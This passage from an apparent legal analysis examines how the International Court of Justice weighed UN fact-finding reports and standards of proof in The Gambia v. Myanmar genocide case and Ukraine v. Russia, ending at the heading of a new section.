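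The main argument against leniency is that people may treat an interim order as a verdict. Joan Donoghue, who presided over the ICJ in January 2024, later told the BBC that the judges had found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, not that the claim of genocide was plausible, as the media often reported. Other courts may start from facts that the ICJ has accepted only provisionally. If those facts later prove wrong, the Court's reputation suffers, and judges who relied on them may be reluctant to admit the mistake.

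The Court does not appear to have changed its approach in 2025 or 2026. In May 2025 it rejected Sudan's request for measures against the United Arab Emirates, which Sudan accused of supporting a militia responsible for genocide in Darfur. The Court rejected the request because it manifestly lacked jurisdiction, so the order does not show how it would have treated the evidence.

### Why an interim order proves little on the merits

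An interim order shows that the judges considered a report good enough to establish a risk. At the merits stage, they decide whether the state broke the law and apply a much higher standard of proof. By then, the respondent has also had years to examine the report. A finding such as "torture is probably continuing" may justify immediate protection but not be enough to hold a state responsible.

Ukraine obtained an interim order on a claim that it later lost. In 2017 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars. In its 2024 judgment, the Court held that Russia had disobeyed this order, but rejected Ukraine's claim that the ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination. The evidence suggested to the judges that Russia had banned the body because of its leaders' political activities, not their ethnicity. The Court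 did find that Russia's conduct on schooling violated the treaty against racial discrimination.

The Gambia eventually won as well, but the 2020 order had not settled how much weight the FFM's reports deserved. According to Opinio Juris, The Gambia had to argue for them again at the January 2026 hearings, where it compared them with *The Fall of Srebrenica*. Myanmar replied that UN status alone gives a report no weight, and that the judges should examine its sources, method, quality and access. The Gambia accused Myanmar of trying to disqualify the evidence because of gaps caused by Myanmar's own refusal to cooperate.

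## Whether a lower standard of proof disqualifies a report

Opinio Juris records that Myanmar's lawyers also argued that "no reliance can be placed" on the FFM's findings because of their standard of proof. The FFM had reported what it had reasonable grounds to believe, whereas the Court had to be fully convinced. This objection would have ruled out the FFM's reports regardless of their sources. If it were right, hardly any inquiry report could help to prove genocide, since most commissions use the FFM's standard.

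On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that a lower standard of proof disqualifies a report. It treated the lower standard as a reason for caution but still relied on the reports. The judgment devotes 54 paragraphs (78 to 131) to questions of proof, including 24 on fact-finding by third parties. In 2005, the Court had set out its criteria for evidence in one paragraph.

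### Why The Gambia called the reports authoritative

The Gambia's lawyers defended the FFM's 2018 and 2019 reports as "authoritative" by describing the work behind them. They cited 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Kingdom for the 2018 report, and more than 400 interviews for the 2019 report, according to extracts from the hearing record on Hypothesis (2026), a web annotation service. The FFM sought out people of different ethnic and religious backgrounds, members of armed groups and some former Myanmar officials. That variety reduces the risk that many accounts go back to one rumour, because a refugee in Malaysia and a former official are less likely to have picked up the same story than two neighbours in a camp.

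The lawyers then compared the reports with *The Fall of Srebrenica*, to which the Court had given "considerable authority" in 2007. The comparison supports the FFM's reports on independence, since the UN was examining its own peacekeepers' failure at Srebrenica, while the FFM was investigating an army it had no connection to. The comparison is weaker on records. The Srebrenica report drew mainly on what soldiers and observers had written during the attack, but no UN battalion was stationed in the Rohingya villages, so the FFM depended far more on what survivors remembered. Bosnia also had the ICTY's judgments to prove intent, whereas The Gambia had no criminal convictions of that kind.

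The Gambia presented most of its other evidence as support for the FFM. Its counsel said that this material was valuable partly because it agreed with what the FFM and the IIMM had found. They also tried to show that the two standards of proof were closer than they appeared. Philippe Sands, one of its counsel, told the judges that the Court's own test was "fully convinced" and that the Court had never adopted the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". Several states that had joined the case to argue about the treaty's meaning added that UN investigators resemble the "disinterested witness" whom the Court had preferred in 1986.

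A government planning atrocities can keep investigators out, and survivors with relatives still in the country may speak only if nobody publishes their names. The underlying argument was that if reports made under those conditions could not count as evidence, a state could escape responsibility for genocide by closing its borders.

### Myanmar's case against relying on them

In his opening speech for Myanmar on 16 January, Staker (2026), in *Case Concerning the Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, accepted that the Court had given UN reports weight for certain purposes, but said it had never used a report like the FFM's to establish the core facts of a case to which the highest standard of proof applied. That is a fair reading of the earlier judgments. In the Congo case, the judges asked for "convincing" evidence of the army's abuses, and for genocidal intent at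 Srebrenica, they relied on criminal trials.

Staker's best argument was that the Court cannot assess a finding that rests on an anonymous source. When the FFM states that soldiers killed people in a village and cites an unidentified person, the Court can accept or reject the statement, but it doesn't know who the person was or where they were standing. Accepting the statement, he said, would be to "rubber-stamp" it. Myanmar could not test the account either, and neither side knew who most of the hundreds of sources were. He asked whether any national court that respected the rule of law would convict a person of the gravest crime on such material.

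Other documents did not solve the problem, he argued, because many of them also cited anonymous people and they might match parts of the FFM's account without confirming all of it. He then applied the Court's test of source, process and quality, arguing that the eyewitnesses were not neutral, that no court-like process had produced the reports, and that the contents were neither admissions nor agreed facts. In another speech, printed in Yadanarbon News, Myanmar said that overall the reports had "no or no significant evidential weight".

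Three days later Staker told the judges that most of the witnesses were anonymous and came only from refugee camps in Bangladesh, according to Mizzima's *Myanmar junta’s representative lawyer challenges the credibility of anonymous witnesses* (2026). Myanmar also said that the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) had considerable influence in those camps. ARSA is the armed group whose attacks on police and army posts preceded the military operations of 2016 and 2017. If it did control parts of the camps, some refugees may have been afraid to contradict its version of events. The Gambia said that it withheld names for the witnesses' security. Both sides could be right, since witnesses who are in danger for giving evidence may also be under pressure over what they say. The FFM also interviewed people in four other countries, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that witnesses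 were repeating an agreed story.

Staker, for Myanmar, answered the charge that it was making genocide unprovable by saying that the judges could have made their own findings if The Gambia had given them all of the FFM's evidence. This would not have required a prior criminal conviction or oral testimony from every witness. But it would have required witnesses to let the accused government read what they had told investigators in confidence, and many would surely have refused.

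The Court protected one Rohingya survivor, "Witness MS", without hiding the witness from the other side. It heard the testimony in closed session and under a pseudonym, with the lawyers present but barred from disclosing anything that might identify the witness. A court can do this for a few people, but not for the 875 people interviewed for the FFM's first report.

Staker also complained that The Gambia had left the FFM's pages on ARSA out of the extracts it filed. This was a reasonable criticism of The Gambia, which had promised to present the facts objectively. But it undermined his claim that the FFM had told only one side, because the FFM had evidently written those pages.

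### What "reasonable grounds" leaves open

A standard of proof is a minimum, and the evidence for a finding can exceed it. Suppose a commission investigates killings in two villages. It has matching accounts from three refugees for the first village, and for the second it has 30 witnesses from both communities, satellite images, photographs of the bodies and a deserter who admits taking part. The commission reports "reasonable grounds to believe" that killings occurred in both villages, although the evidence from the second might well satisfy a criminal court.

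Myanmar's "no reliance" argument treats the minimum standard of proof the FFM had to meet as if it were the actual strength of the evidence. Opinio Juris called the argument "rhetorically powerful but conceptually unstable" because the FFM's threshold does not bind the Court. The judges can set aside the FFM's conclusion, examine the evidence behind it and apply their own standard.

Judges can apply their own standard of proof to a report's findings only if they can see the evidence. When a report states a conclusion and cites "an interviewee", readers learn little more than that the finding met the commission's minimum standard. Judges could not check such a finding even if the commission had applied the strictest standard, so Myanmar's complaint about anonymous sources is much stronger than its complaint about the standard of proof.

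The Court's earlier practice was mixed. It had given no weight to the ICTY's arrest warrant decisions, which applied a "reasonable grounds" standard, but it had used the Mapping Report, which applied an even lower standard, to assess compensation.

### How the Court assessed the FFM

The Court first confirmed, in paragraph 80, that a finding of genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic notes that the majority kept this standard despite Judge Hilary Charlesworth's invitation to change course. He considers it in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. If he is right, the Court's standard was about as far above the FFM's as it could be.

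The judgment then discusses third-party fact-finding in general (paragraphs 97 to 100), the FFM (101 to 112) and the IIMM (113 to 120). Milanovic found none of it "terribly novel" compared with earlier cases. Both sides had based their arguments on the 2007 test of source, process and quality, and nothing in his account suggests that the Court replaced it.

The Court accepted part of Myanmar's argument about the FFM, agreeing that the reasonable grounds standard was lower than its own and that this warranted some caution in relying on the findings. Even that is an advance on the Congo judgment, in which the Court adopted the findings of UN bodies without asking what standard they had used.

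The Court then examined the FFM's methodology. According to EJIL: Talk!, it found the methodology rigorous and the reports, on the whole, even more credible than similar sources it had relied on in the past. This is easy to defend if the comparison is with the UN material on the Congo. The FFM stated its standard of proof, explained how it chose its sources and spoke to well over a thousand people, whereas the Secretary-General's report on the Congolese rebels acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts. The finding is harder to defend if the comparison is with *The Fall of Srebrenica*, which drew on written records.

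Good methods can partly make up for a low standard of proof. The standard sets the minimum evidence needed for a finding, while the methods affect how often findings are wrong. A team that interviews widely and checks each account will often gather far more evidence than the standard requires. The Court could therefore be cautious about the FFM's standard and still think highly of its work.

The Court did not have to rely on the FFM alone. Before the judgment, Opinio Juris had recommended that the judges use the FFM's reports as a source of patterns and leads, and become fully convinced only by adding courtroom testimony, satellite images and documents from the time. The judgment's structure is consistent with that advice. In the chapter on the facts (paragraphs 132 to 282), the Court devotes 39 paragraphs to the villages of Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, then examines seven other places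 by name before assessing features common to the operations, such as deaths, sexual violence and the destruction of villages. In the Congo case, the judges had made no findings on individual incidents.

This approach also addressed a second defence. Myanmar had argued that even if the Court believed every document The Gambia filed, the documents would show violence on a much smaller scale than The Gambia alleged. By Staker's count, they described violence against uninvolved people in at most 54 places, while the Rohingya had lived in 509 places in northern Rakhine. For many of the 54, he said, they alleged a single incident with one victim or very few. The Court could not answer this objection by finding the FFM credible, because the objection concerned how much the FFM's findings covered. The Court had to establish what happened in particular villages and then decide whether those events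 formed a pattern.

*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the Court found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths (paragraph 253) and that approximately 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed (paragraph 272). The number of villages is easier to verify, since anyone with satellite images can count burned settlements. A death toll without a list of names depends much more on trusting the people who compiled it, so caution about the FFM's standard of proof would matter most there.

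The word "caution" gives future parties little guidance. It could mean that every finding by a commission needs independent support, that only disputed findings do, or merely that judges should read the report with care. The outcome does show that a respondent cannot have a report set aside by pointing to its standard of proof. The six judges who dissented on genocide had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious human rights violations, but disagreed with the majority about what those violations proved.

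### Why the IIMM's reports earned "considerable weight"

The Human Rights Council had asked the FFM to establish what happened and report it publicly. The IIMM, which the Council created in 2018, publishes much less and investigates with criminal trials in mind. EJIL: Talk! describes the IIMM's evidence as subject to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and cites paragraph 119 for the Court's decision to give its reports considerable weight. The IIMM says the Court's confidence extended to its witness statements as well as its reports, and attributes that confidence to its "demanding methodology".

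The IIMM's method differs from the FFM's in ways that help a judge. The IIMM takes signed statements, so a court can read what a witness said instead of an investigator's summary. Its staff include specialists in satellite imagery and online material, and investigators trained in what international courts require. The IIMM explains in *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* that it shares material only if the person who provided it consents and the IIMM is satisfied that sharing it will put nobody at risk. It blacks out identifying details where a witness is in particular danger.

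It also gave the same material to both governments, including a report on ARSA's possession and use of weapons, which could only help Myanmar. Giving the accused state evidence for its defence is a better sign of neutrality than UN status alone.

The two bodies compare as follows:

| | FFM | IIMM |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Establish and report facts about abuses | Collect and preserve evidence for courts |
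| Standard | Reasonable grounds to believe | Suited to criminal trials |
| What the Court could read | Two main reports, of 2018 and 2019, with findings and mostly anonymous sources | Analytical reports and individual witness statements |
| Scale | 875 interviews for the first report, over 400 for the second | Nine reports and 40 statements supplied to the parties, of which The Gambia filed 12 statements |
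| The Court's assessment | Rigorous method, but some caution because of the standard | Considerable weight |

The IIMM gives two different counts of its reports. It lists by title nine that it gave to the parties, and the IIMM (2026) referred in a bulletin after the hearings to "nine Mechanism reports relied upon" at the hearings. But its summary of the judgment says the judges gave considerable weight to "the six analytical reports it produced", without naming them. The most likely explanation is that the parties had nine reports and the Court relied on six of them.

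Staker told the judges that the IIMM had provided "some 42" witness statements, and a moment later said 40. The IIMM's list has 40 statements and two screening notes, which record its meetings with military defectors, so he probably counted the notes the first time. The IIMM also supplied an affidavit by its head, Nicholas Koumjian. The Gambia's lawyers relied on his evidence about why Rohingya witnesses were afraid to give statements.

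### What the stricter body did not cover

Myanmar used the IIMM's high standard against The Gambia. The IIMM was set up to produce evidence for courts, and it had access to the accounts and identities of all the FFM's witnesses. After more than seven years, Staker said, it had provided 40 statements relevant to the allegations, and The Gambia had chosen to file only 12 of them. He invited the judges to "pause and think about this", implying that less of the FFM's account could be supported once it was properly examined.

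That conclusion doesn't follow, because the IIMM describes what it shared as a small but representative part of its relevant evidence, and its rules on consent and risk explain why it held back the rest. Myanmar had the same 40 statements, and its lawyers had every reason to say so if the other 28 contradicted the FFM. Opinio Juris warned that accepting the argument would reward obstruction, because a state could make evidence scarce and then complain about the scarcity.

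Staker had a stronger point when he said that the IIMM's reports did not deal directly with the attacks of 2016 and 2017. Most of the nine reports cover the context of the killings, such as hate speech on Facebook, the detention of Rohingya in Buthidaung prison, a regional military command and two timelines. The main exception is a report on the destruction and seizure of Rohingya property. It describes bulldozers and excavators flattening villages across northern Rakhine and calls this consistent with an organised campaign to erase the Rohingya presence permanently. That is highly relevant to the army's aims, but it can't prove who shot whom in Min Gyi.

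The reports that described the central events in detail used the lower standard of proof, while those with the stricter method covered relatively little of them. The IIMM's 12 filed statements and the witnesses who came to The Hague helped fill the gap, but The Gambia still depended on the FFM for much of northern Rakhine. 11KBW (2026), the chambers of some of The Gambia's lawyers, named both bodies' reports as the notable evidence for The Gambia's case.

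The IIMM's evidence was also not fully separate from the FFM's, because the IIMM knew who the FFM's witnesses were and could interview some of them again. A second interview tests the witness's first account but doesn't add a new eyewitness, so a judge would have to ask how many of the 40 people had already spoken to the FFM.

### Myanmar's refusal to cooperate

Myanmar did not let the FFM in, and then told the Court that the reports reflected only one side. Staker argued that Myanmar was not at fault, because a state has no duty to cooperate with a fact-finding mission. If the Court relied on the reports anyway, he argued, it would in effect force governments to help bodies they were free to ignore. This argument has some merit. The Human Rights Council did not need Myanmar's agreement to create the FFM, and some governments do face hostile majorities in the Council.

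Myanmar had another opportunity to give its side in The Hague, where it filed two rounds of written argument, called a witness and submitted the army's records. The Gambia called those records self-serving and said they needed independent confirmation, much as the Court had been wary of Ugandan officers' affidavits in 2005. Staker objected that this approach left Myanmar to disprove the FFM's findings, although The Gambia had the burden of proof. Just Security had earlier described the position more accurately as a tactical choice. The burden stays with the applicant, but if its evidence is persuasive and the respondent has no good answer, the respondent will probably lose.

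When a state refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, a court can discount the report as one-sided, as Myanmar wanted. It can also take the report as it stands and let the state answer it in court, or count the refusal against the state, reasoning that a government with helpful evidence would have produced it. The Court discussed Myanmar's non-cooperation under its own heading in paragraphs 128 to 131, the last four on evidential weight. It called the FFM's method rigorous even though the investigators had worked from outside the country, so it did not accept that their exclusion had made the reports unusable.

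Counting a state's refusal to cooperate as proof would go considerably further, and the International Court of Justice was cautious about this in older cases. In *Corfu Channel*, it allowed a state that cannot get evidence from another's territory "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", but held that control over territory does not in itself shift the burden of proof. In the Bosnia case, Serbia had blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records. The judges declined to order full copies and only noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions. These precedents allow a judge to excuse gaps in the evidence that the respondent caused, but offer less support for filling those gaps with the applicant's allegations.

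Staker's point about the absence of a duty also held only until January 2020. Myanmar had been free to refuse entry to the FFM, but the Court's interim order then obliged it to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation. The IIMM reports that the Court found a breach of this obligation, which the judgment considers in paragraphs 638 to 642.

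## Moving from reported facts to a legal conclusion

The six dissenting judges in the Myanmar case accepted that serious violations had taken place, so distrust of the FFM does not explain their votes. The difficulty was that treaties often prohibit something narrower than what an inquiry can document. Under the Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and under the treaty against racial discrimination, the treatment must be "based on" race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Investigators can establish that soldiers shot the men of a village, or that most of the people who disappeared belonged to a minority, without establishing that intent or that basis. Ukraine lost most of its case against Russia over Crimea for this reason.

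### Disappearances and torture in Crimea

Russia took control of Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine argued that Russia then ran a campaign of racial discrimination against Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians there. The ICJ's *Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024) asked for "convincing" evidence and did not adopt Russia's argument that such a serious charge needed fully conclusive evidence. Ukraine had to show a significant number of discriminatory acts and then that these formed a pattern. The Court observed that the two governments disagreed less about what had happened than about what could be inferred from it.

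OHCHR had reported that at least 42 people were victims of enforced disappearance between March 2014 and June 2018, and that perpetrators used torture to make people incriminate themselves or testify against others. The Court cited both findings in support of Ukraine's account, and Russia accepted that several of the incidents had occurred.

Ukraine's claim of racial discrimination failed because of the motive for the attacks. Ukraine had relied on OHCHR's reports to prove the violence, but Russia could quote the same reports on the reason for it. OHCHR had described the attacks as "retaliation for their political affiliation or position" and noted that several victims were pro-Ukrainian activists or had links to the Mejlis. The Court held that a person's politics are not part of their ethnic origin, so an attack on an activist for his views is not, as such, racial discrimination.

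Citing UN reports, Ukraine also said that nine out of ten people still missing were Crimean Tatars or ethnic Ukrainians. Russia answered with its prosecutors' statistics, in which ethnic Russians made up almost 80 per cent of all missing persons in Crimea. Those statistics were a poor answer to a claim about abductions, since people go missing for many reasons. But the judges were cautious about Ukraine's figures too. They said they generally give particular weight to reports by organisations with a mandate to monitor an area, but had to consider that OHCHR's monitors had no access to Crimea. They added that the same reports also described violence against people of Russian and Central Asian origin.

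Under the Court's reading of the treaty, a measure that looks neutral can still be discriminatory if it harms one ethnic group more than others. The claim fails, however, if something unrelated to ethnicity can explain the difference. Most of Ukraine's claims failed at this point:

| Claim | What the Court accepted | Why the claim failed or succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Killings, abductions and torture | Several incidents took place | Failed: the evidence suggested political motives |
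| Searches, detentions and prosecutions | They affected Crimean Tatars disproportionately | Failed: not based on ethnic origin |
| Ban on the Mejlis | It affected Crimean Tatars disproportionately | Failed: its leaders' political activities appeared to be the reason |
| Restrictions on cultural gatherings | They affected both groups disproportionately | Failed: not based on ethnic origin |
| Schooling in Crimean Tatar | No proof that its quality had significantly deteriorated | Failed: no pattern of discrimination |
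| Schooling in Ukrainian | A steep fall in pupil numbers | Succeeded: Russia's explanation did not account for the fall |

Ukraine had anticipated the political explanation. It argued that a state could escape the treaty simply by adding a political reason to an ethnic one, and gave the example of 1944, when the Soviet government deported the Crimean Tatars on accusations of collaborating with Germany. The objection is serious, since a government may suspect people of disloyalty because of their ethnicity, in which case their supposed politics are not a separate explanation. A report that records the victims' activism doesn't show whether officials targeted them for their politics or suspected them because of their ethnicity, so Ukraine needed evidence about how Russian officials chose their targets.

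### Why the schooling claim succeeded

According to KHPG, a human rights group in Kharkiv, the Court used OHCHR's finding that the number of pupils taught in Ukrainian fell by 80 per cent in the first year after 2014 and by a further 50 per cent by the following year, leaving about a tenth of the original number. An OSCE report had described the same decline when Ukraine sought interim measures in 2017.

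Russia said that the fall in Ukrainian schooling had natural causes. The judges accepted that many ethnic Ukrainian families had left Crimea. But Ukrainska Pravda's *UN court recognises Russian violations concerning education in Crimea* (2024) quotes the Court's president, Joan Donoghue, as saying they were not convinced that this "can alone account for" a reduction of more than 90 per cent. For departures alone to explain the fall, about nine in ten of the families who wanted Ukrainian schooling would have had to leave within two years.

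Political retaliation could explain why an activist disappeared, but was a much less natural explanation for what happened to thousands of schoolchildren. Language is also closely tied to ethnic origin, so Ukraine did not have to prove what individual officials were thinking. OHCHR's lack of access mattered less too, because a fall in enrolment is easier to establish from outside than a kidnapper's motive. The ICJ (2024) voted thirteen to two on this claim, with Judge Yusuf and Russia's judge ad hoc against.

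Although the Court found that Russia's approach to schooling in Ukrainian breached the treaty, it held that Russia had complied with the part of the 2017 interim order requiring it to ensure that education in Ukrainian was available. The Court found that the ban on the Mejlis violated the order but not the treaty. The same facts may establish a breach of one obligation but not another, even when both obligations concern the same school or institution.

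### Reports that the law made irrelevant

Ukraine had also sued under the treaty against terrorist financing, relying on OSCE monitors' reports of attacks in eastern Ukraine. The ICJ did not need to decide whether those attacks were terrorism, because it read "funds" in the treaty as money and other financial resources, not weapons or training camps. That reading excluded most of what Ukraine said Russia had supplied, however well the monitors had documented the attacks. KHPG records that the judges therefore did not assess the destruction of Flight MH17, the Malaysian airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014.

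Ukraine did win one claim under this treaty. A state must investigate alleged terrorist financing once it receives information that meets a fairly low threshold, and the Court found that Ukraine had supplied enough. The duties to freeze funds and to prosecute arise only when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, which Ukraine's information did not provide. Evidence too weak to prove an offence may therefore still show that a government should have investigated it.

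### Min Gyi

The facts were more disputed in the Myanmar case, and the Court began with three villages. The first was Min Gyi, which the Rohingya call Tula Toli. The FFM reported in 2018 that soldiers had gathered the villagers, separated the men and boys, and killed them. It reported that the soldiers had then taken women and girls to nearby houses, raped them, killed or badly injured them, and set the houses on fire.

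The IIMM (2026) lists Min Gyi among the places that the parties' lawyers examined at the hearings in January 2026. By then, the FFM's account was no longer the judges' only evidence about the army's operations. They also had oral testimony from former residents of the affected villages, written statements, and the IIMM's material. The International Court of Justice devoted paragraphs 186 to 199 of its judgment to Min Gyi and then examined nine other places. AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026) reports the court's finding that soldiers had killed and raped Rohingya, committed violence against children and destroyed villages.

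Events like those the FFM described in Min Gyi can help prove several legal elements, some more easily than others. Killing members of the group is one of the acts the Genocide Convention lists. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Court held that a killing can meet this element even if the law of armed conflict permitted it, so it was not enough for Myanmar to say that its soldiers were fighting a war. Responsibility was also simpler to establish than in the Bosnia case, because the soldiers in northern Rakhine belonged to Myanmar's own army. The killers at Srebrenica belonged to the Bosnian Serb army, and Bosnia had to connect them to Belgrade.

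Intent is much harder to prove from events in a single village, because a local commander might order a massacre out of revenge or to cover up a crime. The way people died can still help prove it, since soldiers who have already rounded up unarmed villagers do not need to kill them to defeat an enemy. Milanovic says that most of the killings and other violence in the case were against people already in the army's power.

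### The estimate of 10,000 deaths

The FFM wrote in 2018 that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative. It was judging a plausible total, not counting bodies or listing names. Eight years later, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court found the evidence sufficient to support an estimate of at least 10,000. The two estimates are closer than their wording suggests, because the FFM, in calling its figure conservative, meant that the true number could be higher.

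News reports were less precise than the judgment. Outlook India's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingya, Cites 10,000 Deaths* (2026) said that the operations killed "around" 10,000 people, while AFP wrote of thousands. A future applicant should quote paragraph 253 of the judgment, because it gives a minimum that the evidence supports rather than a best estimate.

The Court could compare the total with evidence from ten individual villages, but it could not calculate a death toll for the whole region from them. It had to rely on those who had tried to estimate deaths across northern Rakhine, most prominently the FFM. The Court probably also relied on the FFM for its finding that approximately 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, since the FFM had published exactly that number. When a judge cites a UN figure after hearing other evidence, it does not necessarily mean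 that the judge has recalculated it.

The killing element does not require a particular number of deaths, so it would be satisfied even if the estimate were thousands too high. The number matters more for intent, because the Court treated the scale of the violence as one reason to infer that the army meant to destroy the group. Even there, a moderate error would probably not have changed the result. More than 7,000 deaths were enough at Srebrenica, although the Court also had other evidence of a plan in that case.

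### The only reasonable inference

Governments seldom announce that they intend to destroy a people. The ICJ therefore allows an applicant to prove this intent from a pattern of conduct, but only if no other inference could reasonably be drawn from it. Before the judgment, Opinio Juris argued that this test and the "fully conclusive" standard were designed to make findings of genocide rare.

The word "reasonable" excludes far-fetched alternatives. The word "only" is easier to misread, and Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the perpetrators' only intent. Suppose an army decides to kill the people living in a valley because it wants the land for a pipeline. It still intends to destroy the group, so the pipeline is no defence. If the army instead kills some villagers to frighten the others into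 leaving, it may intend to remove the group rather than destroy it. That would be a reasonable alternative to genocidal intent, although the killings would still be grave crimes.

Philippe Sands made this argument for The Gambia at the hearings. The National's *Rohingya targeted for destruction* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "counterterror motive" may have been behind some of Myanmar's actions while genocidal intent also existed. Ukraine similarly argued that a political reason does not cancel an ethnic one. According to Klamberg, all the judges in the Myanmar case accepted that several intentions can exist together, but they disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted.

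### How nine judges found intent

The Gambia asked the Court to infer intent from the scale, nature and gravity of the attacks and from the way they singled out the Rohingya. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, notes that these indicators came from the Court's judgment in the Croatia case.

The Court analysed intent in paragraphs 373 to 468. It began with the context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and the forced displacement of the Rohingya. It then considered how the army had selected villages and victims, and how burned Rohingya land was cleared while organised resettlement brought in other communities. It discussed sexual violence and the targeting of children under a separate heading, as acts that attack the foundations of the group. Finally, it considered how systematic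 and large the operations were.

The judges considered other explanations only after that. Myanmar said its forces had been fighting ARSA, and the Court accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts. But according to the unofficial guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court also found that much about the operations did not fit the aim of fighting insurgents. The majority was fully convinced that Myanmar's forces had acted with intent to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population, namely those living in northern Rakhine.

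The FFM concluded, on reasonable grounds, that factors allowing an inference of genocidal intent were present. That is a weaker finding than that this inference is the only reasonable one. The FFM's findings therefore supplied many of the facts, but the judges had to test the alternative inferences themselves.

### Forced displacement and collective punishment

The six dissenters were not convinced that the alternatives had been ruled out. According to the guide's summary of their joint opinion, they said that forced displacement and collective punishment could each reasonably explain what the army did.

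Some of the evidence fits displacement at least as well as destruction. An army that wants to expel a population has good reason to burn its homes and settle other people on the land. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, about 70 for every death in the Court's minimum estimate. If the army had meant to kill as many people as it could, one might have expected it to stop more of them from leaving.

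The majority's case is stronger on the treatment of people under the soldiers' control. Killing captive villagers and attacking children goes well beyond what an army needs to do to empty a village, although terror can also make people flee. The judgment also covers attacks on Rohingya who were already leaving, which are hard to explain if the army only wanted them to go. Expulsion can accompany genocide, as it did at Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army expelled women and children while it killed the men.

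The majority seems to have treated the displacement as part of the context that supports genocidal intent, while the dissenters seem to have treated it as a competing explanation. The FFM could report accurately that hundreds of thousands of people had fled burning villages without settling which view was right.

Collective punishment explains the timing better than displacement does, since the main operations followed ARSA's attacks in August 2017, and it could also explain why soldiers killed people who had done nothing. But punishment may be a motive rather than an alternative intent, because an army can punish a group by destroying part of it. To defeat the claim, the evidence would have to suggest that the soldiers wanted to make the Rohingya suffer without intending to destroy them.

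The majority seems to have had a good answer to the counter-insurgency explanation and a reasonable one to collective punishment. Displacement is the hardest alternative to rule out because it explains so much of the same evidence. The majority's conclusion depends on whether the killings, sexual violence and attacks on children were too extensive and deliberate to be merely a way of driving people out.

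### What The Gambia did not prove

The votes varied with the obligation:

| Question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | 9–6 | Yes |
| Did it fail to prevent genocide? | 9–6 | Yes |
| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | 11–4 | Yes |
| Did it fail to pass the laws the Convention requires? | 14–1 | Yes |
| Did it directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | 14–1 | No |

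Myanmar did nothing to hold back the civilians who joined in the attacks, and so failed to prevent genocide. The Court has held since 2007 that a state can breach this duty only if genocide took place, which probably explains why the vote was the same as on the main question.

At least two judges who did not find that Myanmar had committed genocide must have voted against it on the duty to punish, which the Court treated as including a duty to investigate. One plausible explanation is that these judges thought the allegations were serious enough to require a proper investigation but were not fully convinced that they were true. Ukraine won its claim about investigating terrorist financing on similar reasoning.

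The Gambia had alleged four of the acts listed in the Convention. The Court found that one of them, imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group, had not been conclusively proved. The judgment includes restrictions on marriage and births among the discriminatory policies it describes. But a restriction, however discriminatory and cruel, meets this part of the definition only if the state intended it to prevent births.

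The incitement claim failed even though the Court had examined hate speech by Senior General Min Aung Hlaing and the armed forces, as well as a network of military accounts on Facebook, and had used anti-Rohingya hate speech as one factor in finding genocidal intent. Hateful statements can show how officials regarded a group, but they amount to incitement only if they directly and publicly call on others to commit genocide. A report that quotes such statements accurately may therefore help prove intent but not incitement.

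### Disputes about the reports and disputes about the law

Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's judgment takes a new approach that makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They add that blurring these categories will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protection. The concern is reasonable. Most campaigns of ethnic cleansing involve killing, rape and burned villages, and if judges can readily infer an intent to destroy from those acts, the separate crime of genocide loses much of its meaning.

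Klamberg's distinction offers the best reply. An army's wish to expel a group cannot automatically rule out genocide, because a state could then defend itself against one atrocity by admitting to another. Klamberg does not think this settles every case, and he argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Under such a method, displacement would count as a defence only if the evidence suggested that the army had wanted to expel the Rohingya but not to destroy them.

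Commentators also differ on how new the judgment is. Cohen and Shany call it a landmark that unsettles the law. Milanovic thinks most of what the Court said about the definition of genocide and about evidence restated its earlier positions. In his earlier EJIL: Talk! post, he wrote that the judges disagreed mainly about proof. Both views could be partly right, because a court can keep the wording of a test and still apply it less strictly than before.

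The dispute over the reports themselves was mostly between Myanmar and The Gambia, and concerned anonymous witnesses, the FFM's lack of access and how many villages the evidence covered. Better records could help settle such disagreements. The nine judges and the six disagreed largely about what to infer from the evidence. More interviews with survivors of the same massacres would probably not have persuaded the six dissenters. Evidence of an order to kill everyone in a village might have, while evidence of an order to leave the road to Bangladesh open could have strengthened their case.

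The meaning of "destroy" is a purely legal question. Opinio Juris's *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) notes that both governments accepted the established reading that perpetrators must seek the group's physical or biological destruction. If the word also covered breaking up a community so that it could no longer exist as a group, permanent expulsion might be evidence of genocide. Displacement would then be a much weaker alternative explanation, even if the facts in the FFM's reports stayed the same.

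## How criminal and human rights courts use inquiry reports

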